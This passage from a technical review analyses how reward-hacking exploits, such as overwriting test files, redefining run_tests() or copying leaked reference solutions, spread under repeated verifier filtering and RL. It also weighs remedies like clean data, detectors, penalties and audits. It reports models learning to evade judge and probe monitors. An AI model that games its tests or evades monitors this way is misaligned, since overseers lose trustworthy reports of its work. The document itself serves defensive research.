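Later papers limit this reassurance further. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated pool can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes strong model collapse, a result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites the same line of work as evidence that mixing in real data doesn't always prevent collapse. These findings are compatible with the bound above, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit from round to round, while strong model collapse is about whether more data still helps.

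A category can also keep its share while its contents change. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on a mixture of real clothing pictures and the previous model's output, some of it randomly perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbations pushed other items across the classifier's loose boundary for bags and made the real bags less typical. A crude exploit detector could mislead a developer in the same way, because its count can stay level while the exploits it counts change.

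Zhang and colleagues also tried to forecast six rounds from measurements of single rounds, much as one would extrapolate from a growth factor measured once. On nine of ten simple generators, the forecast probability of losing the core of the rare group was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. On the tenth, whose behaviour drifted from round to round, it was off by 16.4 points. Extrapolating a growth factor would fail for the same reason if the pass rates changed between rounds.

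### What a filter does to a rare output

Filtering changes the average share of a rare output from one round to the next, according to the selection rule. Without a filter, the share moves up or down only by chance, and its average stays the same.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts use an exploit that always passes, while honest attempts keep passing half the time. Without filtering, the exploit has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. With filtering, each of the 100 attempts has only a 20% chance of dying out, so the chance that they all do is negligible. Even if only one of the 10,000 attempts used the exploit, the exploit would have an 80% chance of persisting, compared with 1 in 10,000 without the filter.

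Keeping the old data slows this growth a great deal but doesn't stop it. Suppose the starting data set contains 1% exploits and each round adds an equally large batch of accepted samples. If the model reproduces the whole pool, it uses the exploit in 4.3% of attempts after seven rounds, compared with 56.4% when each batch replaces the last. With accumulation, the exploit would take more than 350 rounds to reach half of all attempts. While the exploit is rare, its share after n rounds grows roughly in proportion to n^(g − 1) with accumulation and g^n with replacement, where g is the growth factor.

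*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about variety. Its motivating example is a hospital or bank that filters generated data by comparing them with its own small, unrepresentative records. In the paper's model, the data follow a bell curve in several dimensions, and each round keeps the samples closest to a preferred point. Even when all earlier data stay in the pool, the average moves to the preferred point and the spread shrinks to zero as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly.

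Their filter always selects the closest samples, however good they have all become, so it keeps narrowing the range of samples. A pass-or-fail check, by contrast, stops selecting among attempts once they all pass. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse in filtered loops to selection toward a single objective, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards.

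### Convergence to whatever scores highest

Ferbach and colleagues, whose result on surviving proportions came up earlier, model a website that shows a user K images and trains its next generator on the one the user picks. The probability of picking an image is proportional to e^r, where r is the reward that the user attaches to it. With p_t(x) for the probability of output x in round t, the ideal update is:

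p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × average of [K × e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x₁)} + … + e^{r(x_{K−1})})]

The average is over the K − 1 competing outputs, which also come from the current model. As K grows, the factor approaches e^{r(x)} divided by the average of e^r over all outputs. This is the selection rule with e^r in place of the pass rate.

An output's share can grow by at most a factor of K per round, where K is the number of options compared. If a rare exploit has an e^r that is g times that of every honest output, its share is multiplied by Kg / (g + K − 1) each round. For g = 2, that factor is 1.33 with two options and 1.6 with four, and it approaches 2 as K grows. A user who compares two images at a time therefore amplifies a flaw in their taste more slowly than one who compares more.

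In the limit, only the highest-scoring outputs remain, provided they had some probability at the start. The theorem holds even if the scores are wrong, so if an exploit scores higher than every genuine solution, the genuine solutions disappear. Because the theorem assumes unlimited samples, the output that remains could even be an exploit too rare to appear in a real run.

The pass rate gave such poor warning in the earlier examples because it rises most once the exploit is already common, and a related formula explains why. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) show in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that, in the limit of many options, the average score rises each round by at least the variance of the scores divided by their mean. Suppose the scores are pass rates, an exploit always passes, and honest attempts pass half the time.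 When the exploit makes up 1% of attempts, nearly all attempts have the same pass rate, so the variance is tiny and the average pass rate rises by only 0.5 percentage points in the next round. When the exploit makes up 50%, the average rises by 8.3 points.

Ferbach and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 and retrained the generator. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate, as expected. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. Although this reward didn't target a particular class, the class shares still drifted further apart, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of picture than others. Mixing in real images kept the shares roughly even.

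The classifier in the second experiment resembles a verifier with an unintended bias. A developer who asked for clear pictures would have received mostly pictures from the classes that it classified most easily.

### Convergence to the verifier's own belief

Ferbach and colleagues treat the reward as the goal. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead study how close the model gets to the truth when the verifier is slightly wrong about it.

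Yi and colleagues use linear regression, where the task is to estimate a set of coefficients. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. In each round the current model generates data, the verifier rejects some of the points, and a new model is fitted to the rest. Yi and colleagues prove that the distance between the model and the verifier's estimate shrinks by a constant factor per round, apart from sampling noise, which vanishes if the data sets keep growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

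Early gains can therefore reverse. In a one-number example, the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8. Each round halves the model's distance to the verifier's estimate, so its error falls from 2 to 0.25 after two rounds, then grows toward 1.

| After round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
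| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| Many | 11 | 1 |

Someone who stopped after two rounds would conclude that the verifier works well. The final model is still better than the first, because the verifier's error of 1 is smaller than the model's original error of 2. If the verifier's estimate were 13, training would eventually make the model worse than it was at the start.

In the paper's regression model, the early gain comes largely from reduced variance. Filtering out implausible points makes the estimate less sensitive to random variation in the original sample, and this benefit can outweigh the bias the verifier introduces.

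The three experiments support different parts of the theory. In simulated regressions, the sample grew from 100 to 5,500 points over 60 rounds, and the model converged to a biased verifier's estimate rather than the true coefficients. With an unbiased verifier, filtered training beat unfiltered training throughout.

The image test began with a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real pictures. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and the researchers kept the 10% of images per digit that it rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off over 40 rounds. The best score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer real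 pictures, the generator plateaued earlier or declined, while unfiltered training ruined it.

We can learn less about biased verifiers from the text test. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off. But the verifier and the test used the same kind of score, based on comparison with a reference answer, so the plateau can't be due to a difference between what the verifier selected for and what the test measured. It looks more like the slowing gains in Strozzi's experiment with exact checking, where the model was running out of tasks that it could already sometimes solve.

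An exploit also fits this theory imperfectly. Yi and colleagues' verifier accepts points around one centre, and every model moves toward it. Unit tests accept both correct programs and programs that overwrite the test file, which have no sensible midpoint. A model moves toward one or the other depending on how often it produces each and how often each passes. The theory fits the near-miss verifiers in the arithmetic experiments better, because accepting answers only above the true value shifts the centre of the accepted answers.

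### How many wrong labels can one round tolerate?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a threshold for a single round. A generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier then accepts or rejects each labelled example, and a simple classifier trains on those that remain. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

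p* = 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR)

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above it.

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the threshold p* is 75%. At that error rate, 750 of 1,000 labels are wrong and 250 are right, and the verifier accepts 225 of each, so its precision is 50%. At lower error rates, most of the accepted labels are right, and with unlimited data even a slim majority is enough for the model to learn the right label with certainty. For the earlier verifier with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 5%, the threshold is 95%, so a model that is wrong 80% of the time would be well below it.

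Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a harder task, in which a transformer predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices. The original model got about 20% right within a tolerance of 1%. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered predictions did worse, even though it saw 50 times as much data as the original. Keeping only correct predictions nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers then let in wrong predictions at random, which lowered p*. The new model stopped beating the original when p* fell to about 0.65.

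Taken literally, the formula would have required a p* of about 0.8 for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. At 0.65, only about a third of the accepted predictions were correct, yet the new model still matched the old one. Matching the old model is easier than reaching perfect accuracy. Numerical errors can also differ from one another, so they don't all reinforce the same wrong answer, as they must when there are only two labels.

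With an exploit, the threshold makes the data look safer than it is. The theorem assumes that examples pass the filter independently of one another, and it uses one FPR for the whole data set. An exploit's false positives are concentrated on the problems where honest work fails. In the earlier mixed set of problems, exploits made up only 1.4% of the pooled data but half of the accepted samples for hard problems. If the honest pass rate on those problems were 0.005 instead of 0.01, two thirds of their accepted samples would be exploits. The data set as a whole would still look very safe, but the model could learn to solve easy problems honestly and cheat on hard ones. Yi and colleagues similarly object that treating generated data as correct labels with random noise ignores how errors depend on the question.

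The threshold also applies to only one round and doesn't predict the rates in the next, which can change as exploits replace ordinary mistakes.

Feng and colleagues' last experiment shows why developers have to measure these rates on the model's own output. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise news and tried several ways of selecting its summaries to train a second model. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but using it as the verifier worked only about as well as selecting at random. Using Llama-2 to select the summaries that were most predictable to it worked better, though the gain may come partly from choosing easier articles. An estimate of p* made before training predicted this order.

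In simulations with a weak verifier, about 10,000 selected examples also trained a better classifier than a larger number did. With more data, the classifier has less random error but learns the verifier's bias more precisely.

### Hostile and inconsistent selection

Two papers from 2025 extend Ferbach and colleagues' model to selection that doesn't follow a single, correct reward. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a company pays people to pick bad images on a rival's website. A fraction φ of the choices then follow a hostile reward, and the rest follow the true one.

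Honest choices raise the average true reward in proportion to the variance of the true reward. Hostile choices change it in proportion to φ times the covariance between the true and hostile rewards. The model still improves if the two rewards are positively correlated, but improvement is no longer guaranteed if they are negatively correlated.

We can split a flawed verifier in the same way, into a part that follows correctness and a part that follows an irrelevant feature. The covariance then corresponds to Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, which was positive for phrases that tended to appear in correct answers.

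In tests on CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang gave each of the ten classes a different value and flipped the preference in 20% of the comparisons. When they chose the flips to do the most damage, the average reward fell steadily, and the generator came to produce mainly the least-valued classes. When they flipped preferences at random, the reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. Adding real images brought the mix of classes closer to the real data but not to what users wanted. This suggests that, in self-training, ordinary examples can keep a model near its starting behaviour without teaching it which accepted attempts were bad.

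Zhao and colleagues study raters who disagree, modeling each rater's score as a common reward plus personal noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every output, it doesn't change which outputs win. If the distribution varies by output, the outputs with the highest average of e raised to the rater's score win. Rad and colleagues and Egashira and colleagues found the same distinction, between random and systematic errors, in reinforcement learning.

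Zhao and colleagues show that when training uses only selected outputs, a small change in the rewards can completely change the outcome that training converges to. Suppose one strategy passes 90.0% of the time and another passes 90.1%. The second eventually takes over, but a verifier flaw that raised the first strategy's pass rate by 0.2 percentage points would reverse the result. At these rates, the second strategy's share relative to the first takes over 600 rounds to double, so this instability matters only in very long runs. Mixing enough reference data into every round makes the final outcome stable.

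### Older forms of self-training

Researchers ran into the same problem long before large language models. In bootstrapped fact extraction, a program starts with a short list of known examples, such as city names. It finds phrases that often appear around those names in text, uses the phrases to find more cities, and repeats. If a wrong name gets onto the list, the program can pick up phrases that lead it to more wrong names, a process called semantic drift.

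In a well-known case, NELL (the Never-Ending Language Learner), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began running on web pages in 2010, accepted "internet cookies" as a baked good. It then classified files as baked goods too, because people write about deleting both cookies and files. The phrase about deleting things worked like an exploit, since it let in many related mistakes.

Komachi and colleagues (2008) explained semantic drift with linear algebra. In a simplified extraction program, each round multiplies the scores of candidate words by the same matrix, which records how often words share phrases. Repeated multiplication pulls almost any starting scores toward the matrix's dominant eigenvector, the pattern the matrix stretches most. The final ranking then depends on the matrix rather than the examples the researcher supplied.

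Suppose each round doubles the scores of city names and triples those of a group of common words. If the cities start with scores 100 times as high, the common words overtake them in round 12. The ratio of the common words' scores to the cities' scores is multiplied by 1.5 each round, so it compounds like a growth factor of 1.5.

Pseudo-labelling is the most common form of self-training in image recognition. A classifier labels new pictures, keeps the labels it is confident about, and trains on them. If a confident label is wrong, training on it makes the classifier more confident in the error, which researchers call confirmation bias. The majority-vote verifier has the same weakness. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a recent analysis of repeated pseudo-labelling in linear regression, which found that the model gradually loses the true signal, faster in some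 directions than in others.

Self-training can also correct its own mistakes, as Colin Wei and colleagues (2020) proved under three main conditions. The first classifier must already label most of each class correctly. The new classifier must give similar inputs the same label. Any small group of examples must have many similar examples outside the group, a property called expansion. Mislabelled examples are then similar to many correctly labelled ones, so a classifier that has to label similar examples alike does best by correcting the mistakes.

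An exploit can break the last step of that argument. The programs most similar to one that overwrites the test file also overwrite it, and the verifier accepts them too, so there are no correctly labelled neighbours to correct the error. The wrong MBPP programs that Zhang found, which looked like honest attempts and differed from one another, are better candidates for this kind of correction, provided that similar programs receive correct verdicts. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of inputs, but a language model that learns an exploit changes which programs it writes.

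### What carries over to exploits

The convergence results for filtered loops apply most directly here because they depend only on scores and starting shares. They predict the direction of change better than the outcome of a particular run. Ferbach et al. and Zhao et al. keep each output's score fixed, so their results don't account for the levelling off that can happen when honest work improves.

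As in model collapse, self-training can lose rare outputs by chance. This can help by removing a rare exploit, but it is just as likely to remove a correct method that is equally rare and passes the verifier equally often. Larger samples make both losses less likely.

Distance from the original data is a poor measure of harm in self-training. Collapse studies can use it because they start with real text or pictures and want the model's output to keep resembling them. But a coding model that solves 20% of its problems should move away from its starting behaviour. If it improved until it solved 60%, its failed programs would become rarer and its output might become less varied. The same could happen if it learned to overwrite the test file on those problems instead of solving them, so neither perplexity under the original model nor a count of distinct programs would reliably distinguish real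 improvement from test tampering.

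## What slows or reverses the growth?

A rare exploit spreads under repeated filtering when its growth factor, a/s, is above 1. Developers can lower a by repairing the verifier, raise s by helping the model solve more problems without the exploit, or change the training data after the verifier has run. Of the measures discussed earlier, checking a solution's steps lowers the pass rate of faulty work, capping samples per problem changes which problems supply the data, and keeping old data slows the growth without stopping it.

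The growth factor can be large in practice. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which the model found copies of the reference solution left on the machine. It used them in 12.33% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, and in 42.84% of the rewarded ones. The odds of the exploit were therefore about 5.3 times as high among rewarded attempts as among all attempts. If we count every reward as a pass, that ratio is a/s.

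The developers then removed the leaks and protected the test files. If no copy remains, a falls to zero for this exploit and the developer needs no other remedy. The hard part is finding every loophole. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had a model search their coding tasks for exploits before training. It found many not seen in earlier runs, and each cleanup exposed more, so they repeated the search until it found none. During training they kept auditing attempts and gave confirmed exploits a reward of zero. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts, though that figure excludes any the audits missed.

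### Adding clean data or removing exploits

Suppose a fraction m of every training set is honest work known to be free of exploits, and the rest is whatever the verifier accepted. If the model imitates the whole set, the selection rule becomes:

new x = (1 − m) × x × a / (x × a + (1 − x) × s)

While x is small, the denominator is close to s, so each round multiplies the share by (1 − m) × a/s. The exploit fades if that number is below 1, which means

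m > 1 − s/a

With less clean data, the share settles where the new x equals the old one. Cancelling x from both sides and solving gives

x* = ((1 − m) × a − s) / (a − s)

A detector works differently. If it removes a fraction d of the accepted exploits before training, it lowers their effective pass rate from a to (1 − d) × a. Growth reverses when this drops below s, or

d > 1 − s/a

Both remedies have the same threshold. For an exploit that always passes, the threshold is 50% when half of honest attempts pass and 10% when 90% pass. For the *Maco-RL* exploit, it would have been about 81%.

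The table shows what happens to an exploit that starts at 1% of attempts, with a = 1 and s = 0.5. The first column gives m for clean data and d for a detector.

| m or d | Clean data, round 7 | Clean data, long run | Detector, round 7 | Detector, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.4% | 100% | 56.4% | 100% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 60% | 21.3% | 100% |
| 40% | 3.2% | 20% | 3.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 0% | 1.0% | 1% |
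| 60% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

Below the threshold, a detector only delays the takeover, while clean data also limits how far the exploit can spread. Exactly 50% clean data does remove the exploit, but the exploit's share takes 100 rounds to halve. Together, 30% clean data and a detector that catches 30% of exploits reduce the growth factor from 2 to 0.98.

These thresholds are derived rather than measured, and none of the experiments in this section varied m or d over several rounds of filtering. The theory of model collapse has a similar condition. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that retraining on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the real share is large enough and the first model is already close to the truth.

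Clean data helps only while it stays in the training data. In Countdown-Code, 98.8% of the fine-tuning examples were honest, but Qwen2.5-7B still learned to cheat during the reinforcement learning that followed, which used none of them. A fixed set of clean examples also loses influence as the accepted data grow. Over the three rounds with Godot games, the original examples' share of the training data fell from 62% to 47% and then 37%. Only the first-round share would have been large enough to stop an exploit with a growth factor of 2 from spreading.

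Hard problems need far more clean data. If only 1% of honest attempts pass, the threshold for an exploit that always passes is 99% clean data. Honest solutions to easy problems may not help much, because the model could learn to use the exploit only on hard ones. The developer is already short of honest solutions to hard problems.

False alarms make a detector less effective at slowing growth. If it also discards a fraction e of the honest samples, the growth factor becomes (1 − d) × a / ((1 − e) × s). With a = 1 and s = 0.5, a detector that catches 60% of exploits but discards 20% of honest work stops the share of exploits from growing but does not reduce it.

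Some evidence suggests that removing exploits works. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tested a detector in one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics and code. Removing the flagged samples reduced exploitation and improved true performance. Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies in Countdown-Code and got the best result by deleting the roughly 190 cheating examples before fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 78% of puzzles without cheating. This remedy required a perfect check of the fine-tuning data, but the check was needed only once.

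The closest test of the detector threshold over a long run is the arithmetic experiment in which the word "python" fooled the verifier only some of the time. A trigger that works half the time is like one that always works but faces a detector that catches half of exploits (d = 0.5). Under the rule, a detector would have had to catch 80% of exploits at the models' starting accuracy of about 20%. The equivalent of catching 50% was enough to stop the models from exploiting the flaw, perhaps because the threshold falls as honest work improves.

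### Penalising flagged attempts or discarding them

In reinforcement learning, a developer can discard a flagged attempt (screening) or subtract something from its reward (a penalty). *Steering RL Training* compared these two options using Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on 992 medium and hard programming problems. The prompt named run_tests() as the function that would check the solution, and the model could pass by writing its own version of that function. Before training, it did so or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. With no intervention, the model learned the exploit in every run within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models used it on 79% of test attempts.

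With a detector that was always right, penalties kept exploits near 0% and screening kept them at 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained on a version of the task without the loophole. The small rise under screening surprised the researchers. The model kept trying to override the tests in attempts that didn't count as exploits, and screening didn't discourage these attempts.

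The results were more mixed with less accurate detectors, each of which the researchers tried in three runs per method:

- A simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, with random errors, let the exploit take off in one run with penalties. The average exploit rate was 15%.
- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was about 80% accurate during training. Penalties based on it kept exploits at 0%, but one run with screening took off.
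- A language model acting as judge was only about 50% accurate during training, although it caught roughly 85–95% of exploits. Its penalties still gave some protection, while two of the three runs with screening took off.

Four screening runs and one penalty run ended with exploit rates above 20%, but penalties hurt coding ability more. At the average detector accuracy of 75%, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more test problems than those trained with penalties (95% CI 0.3–4.3), which matters when the untrained model solved only about 12%. GRPO applies a penalty to the whole attempt, so a false alarm discourages honest code.

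The reward values explain how a 90% accurate detector can fail. A correct solution earned 3 points, properly formatted code earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. An exploit that the detector caught 90% of the time averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. If the detector also penalised 10% of honest attempts, honest attempts averaged 0.2 + 3s points, where s is their success rate. The exploit therefore earned more whenever s was below 20%, which is about where the model started on the training problems. Raising the penalty to 4 would have cut the exploit's average to −0.1, but each false alarm would also have taken more reward from honest attempts.

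Screening can fail in another way. In one run, the detector discarded so many attempts that the few exploits it missed dominated the update.

Khalifa and colleagues had more success with penalties, probably because cheating in Countdown-Code always involves editing a file, which a simple comparison can detect. Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 kept cheating below 20%, and honest performance recovered. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests suppressed cheating faster, but the stricter version of the instructions drove honest performance to zero.

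### Exploits that the detector misses

The threshold for d assumes that the detector catches every version of an exploit equally often. Suppose an exploit makes up 1% of attempts and comes in two versions, a common one at 0.9% of attempts and a rare one at 0.1%. If the detector always catches the common version and never catches the rare one, it catches 90% of exploits overall, well above the 50% threshold.

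After one ideal round, the common version is gone. The odds of the rare version keep doubling, and by round 10 it makes up more than half of all attempts. Without a detector, exploits would have reached that point in round 7, so the detector delayed it by only three rounds. The number of detections has also fallen to zero, which is what a developer would see if the detector had worked.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) followed up on *Steering RL Training* with ten runs per setting and twice as many steps, and found the same weakness. Most runs ended in exploitation despite penalties from a judging model or from a probe trained on other kinds of data. Simulated detectors with random errors did as well as the judge and probe or better, even when they were less accurate at the start. The models had learned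 to write exploits that the judge missed, and they can't learn to evade random errors in this way.

A second detector may not solve the problem. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. Stronger judges were more robust. Models trained against the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the weakest, although all the judges had looked similar before training. Stronger penalties also suppressed more exploits, but in the most aggressive setting, the models in 40% of runs ended up writing almost only wrong answers.

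A probe trained on examples of the exploit itself worked much better, and the successful probe in *Steering RL Training* was also trained on such examples. Developers therefore have the best chance of suppressing an exploit they already know about.

### Using a perfect verifier some of the time

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasionally using a perfect verifier could rescue training in their arithmetic experiments. Using it once every 10 steps mostly repaired the plateaus but only slightly slowed a collapse. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it every second step.

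The filtering model roughly explains why the frequency matters so much. Suppose each round moves the model 15% of the way towards the accepted data, about the pace estimated earlier for the Godot games. With a = 1 and s = 0.5, a round with the flawed verifier multiplies a rare exploit's share by 1.15, and a round with the perfect one multiplies it by 0.85. If one round in ten uses the perfect verifier, the exploit becomes three times as common every ten rounds (0.85 × 1.15⁹). Alternating the two verifiers multiplies its share by 0.98 every two rounds, so it slowly fades. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so the filtering model explains the pattern but not the exact numbers.

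In most of the runs, the trigger persisted and the flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 1, because the model learned to both include the trigger and solve the sum. A correct answer that contains the trigger passes both verifiers, so neither selects against the trigger. Once nearly every attempt contains it, the flawed verifier accepts everything, and only the perfect verifier provides a useful training signal.

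This leaves a hidden weakness, because the reward would no longer favour correct answers if the developer stopped using the perfect verifier. A model can also use an exploit that seems to make solving the problem unnecessary and still solve the problem. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained without an intervention solved the problem and also wrote their own test function in 14% of test attempts.

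### Raising the honest pass rate

Making honest attempts succeed more often lowers the exploit's growth factor without requiring anyone to recognise the exploit. Wong and colleagues did this by replacing some hard training problems with easier ones, which raised the starting pass rate from 20% to 49%. With no detector, the share of runs that ended in exploitation fell from 100% to 60%. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average. For an exploit that always passes, the change lowers the initial growth factor from 5 to about 2, which is still above 1 and so is consistent with many runs still failing. Doubling the length of the runs with easier problems made little difference.

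Difficulty can also affect how often a model tries to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without training them, on puzzle games such as Wordle, and most cheated more as the games got harder.

The order of the problems also matters, and the evidence here goes against the common practice of starting with easy ones. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Exploits took over earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orderings. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates hard problems, which few honest attempts pass, late in training. Moving gradually from easy to hard problems, which seemed likely to help in the earlier example, may therefore help only if the easy problems teach the model enough to solve the hard ones.

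Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how exploits spread between problems, and used it to choose four new problem orderings. In real training, these orderings delayed the point at which half of all attempts were exploits by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. That point came sooner when there were more attempts per problem. Reordering takes little extra work once the simulator exists, but it leaves the loophole open, and the model could still learn to exploit it in a long enough run.

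### Auditing with a separate check

All of these remedies are easier to manage if the developer knows how common the exploit is, but the verifier can't provide that information. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that if a verifier accepts all correct work, the training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so collecting more of this data can't reveal the errors.

An independent audit of randomly chosen accepted samples can detect growth in exploits. In the example with a = 1 and s = 0.5, an audit of 1,000 samples would find about 20 exploits in the first round and 39 in the second, a larger increase than chance would usually produce. Also auditing a random sample of all attempts would give an estimate of a/s, as the *Maco-RL* figures did. The main drawback is the time it takes to check so many samples properly in every round.

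The developer can use the audit to decide when to stop training or repair the verifier, but the audit doesn't slow the exploit itself. It must stay separate from training to remain informative. If the developer keeps only samples that pass the audit, the audit becomes part of the verifier, and training favours exploits the audit misses.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the verifier's scores with those that a panel of models not used in training gave the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. A stronger verifier, which agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts instead of 76–82%, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

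*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* used held-out tasks to check agents that repeatedly rewrite code to raise its score. The share of cases in which the score improved without better performance on the held-out tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticise their own work lowered that share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases on one benchmark, but on the other it had no consistent effect and made things worse in some settings.

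Developers can also train on audit results, but the audit then stops being an independent measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tested this over 20 rounds with a small model that had to replace digits in a sequence, while the verifier checked only the last two. The prompt contained a wrong answer with the right ending, which the model could copy to pass. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of test answers were accepted and 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to push the model away from exploits, 95.2% of test answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2%.

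The audits in that experiment were always right, and the task had one planted exploit. The paper's guarantee requires the audits to cover every exploit the model produces. With partial coverage, the correction works only if making the audited exploits less likely also makes the others less likely, and this might not happen for an unusual variant.
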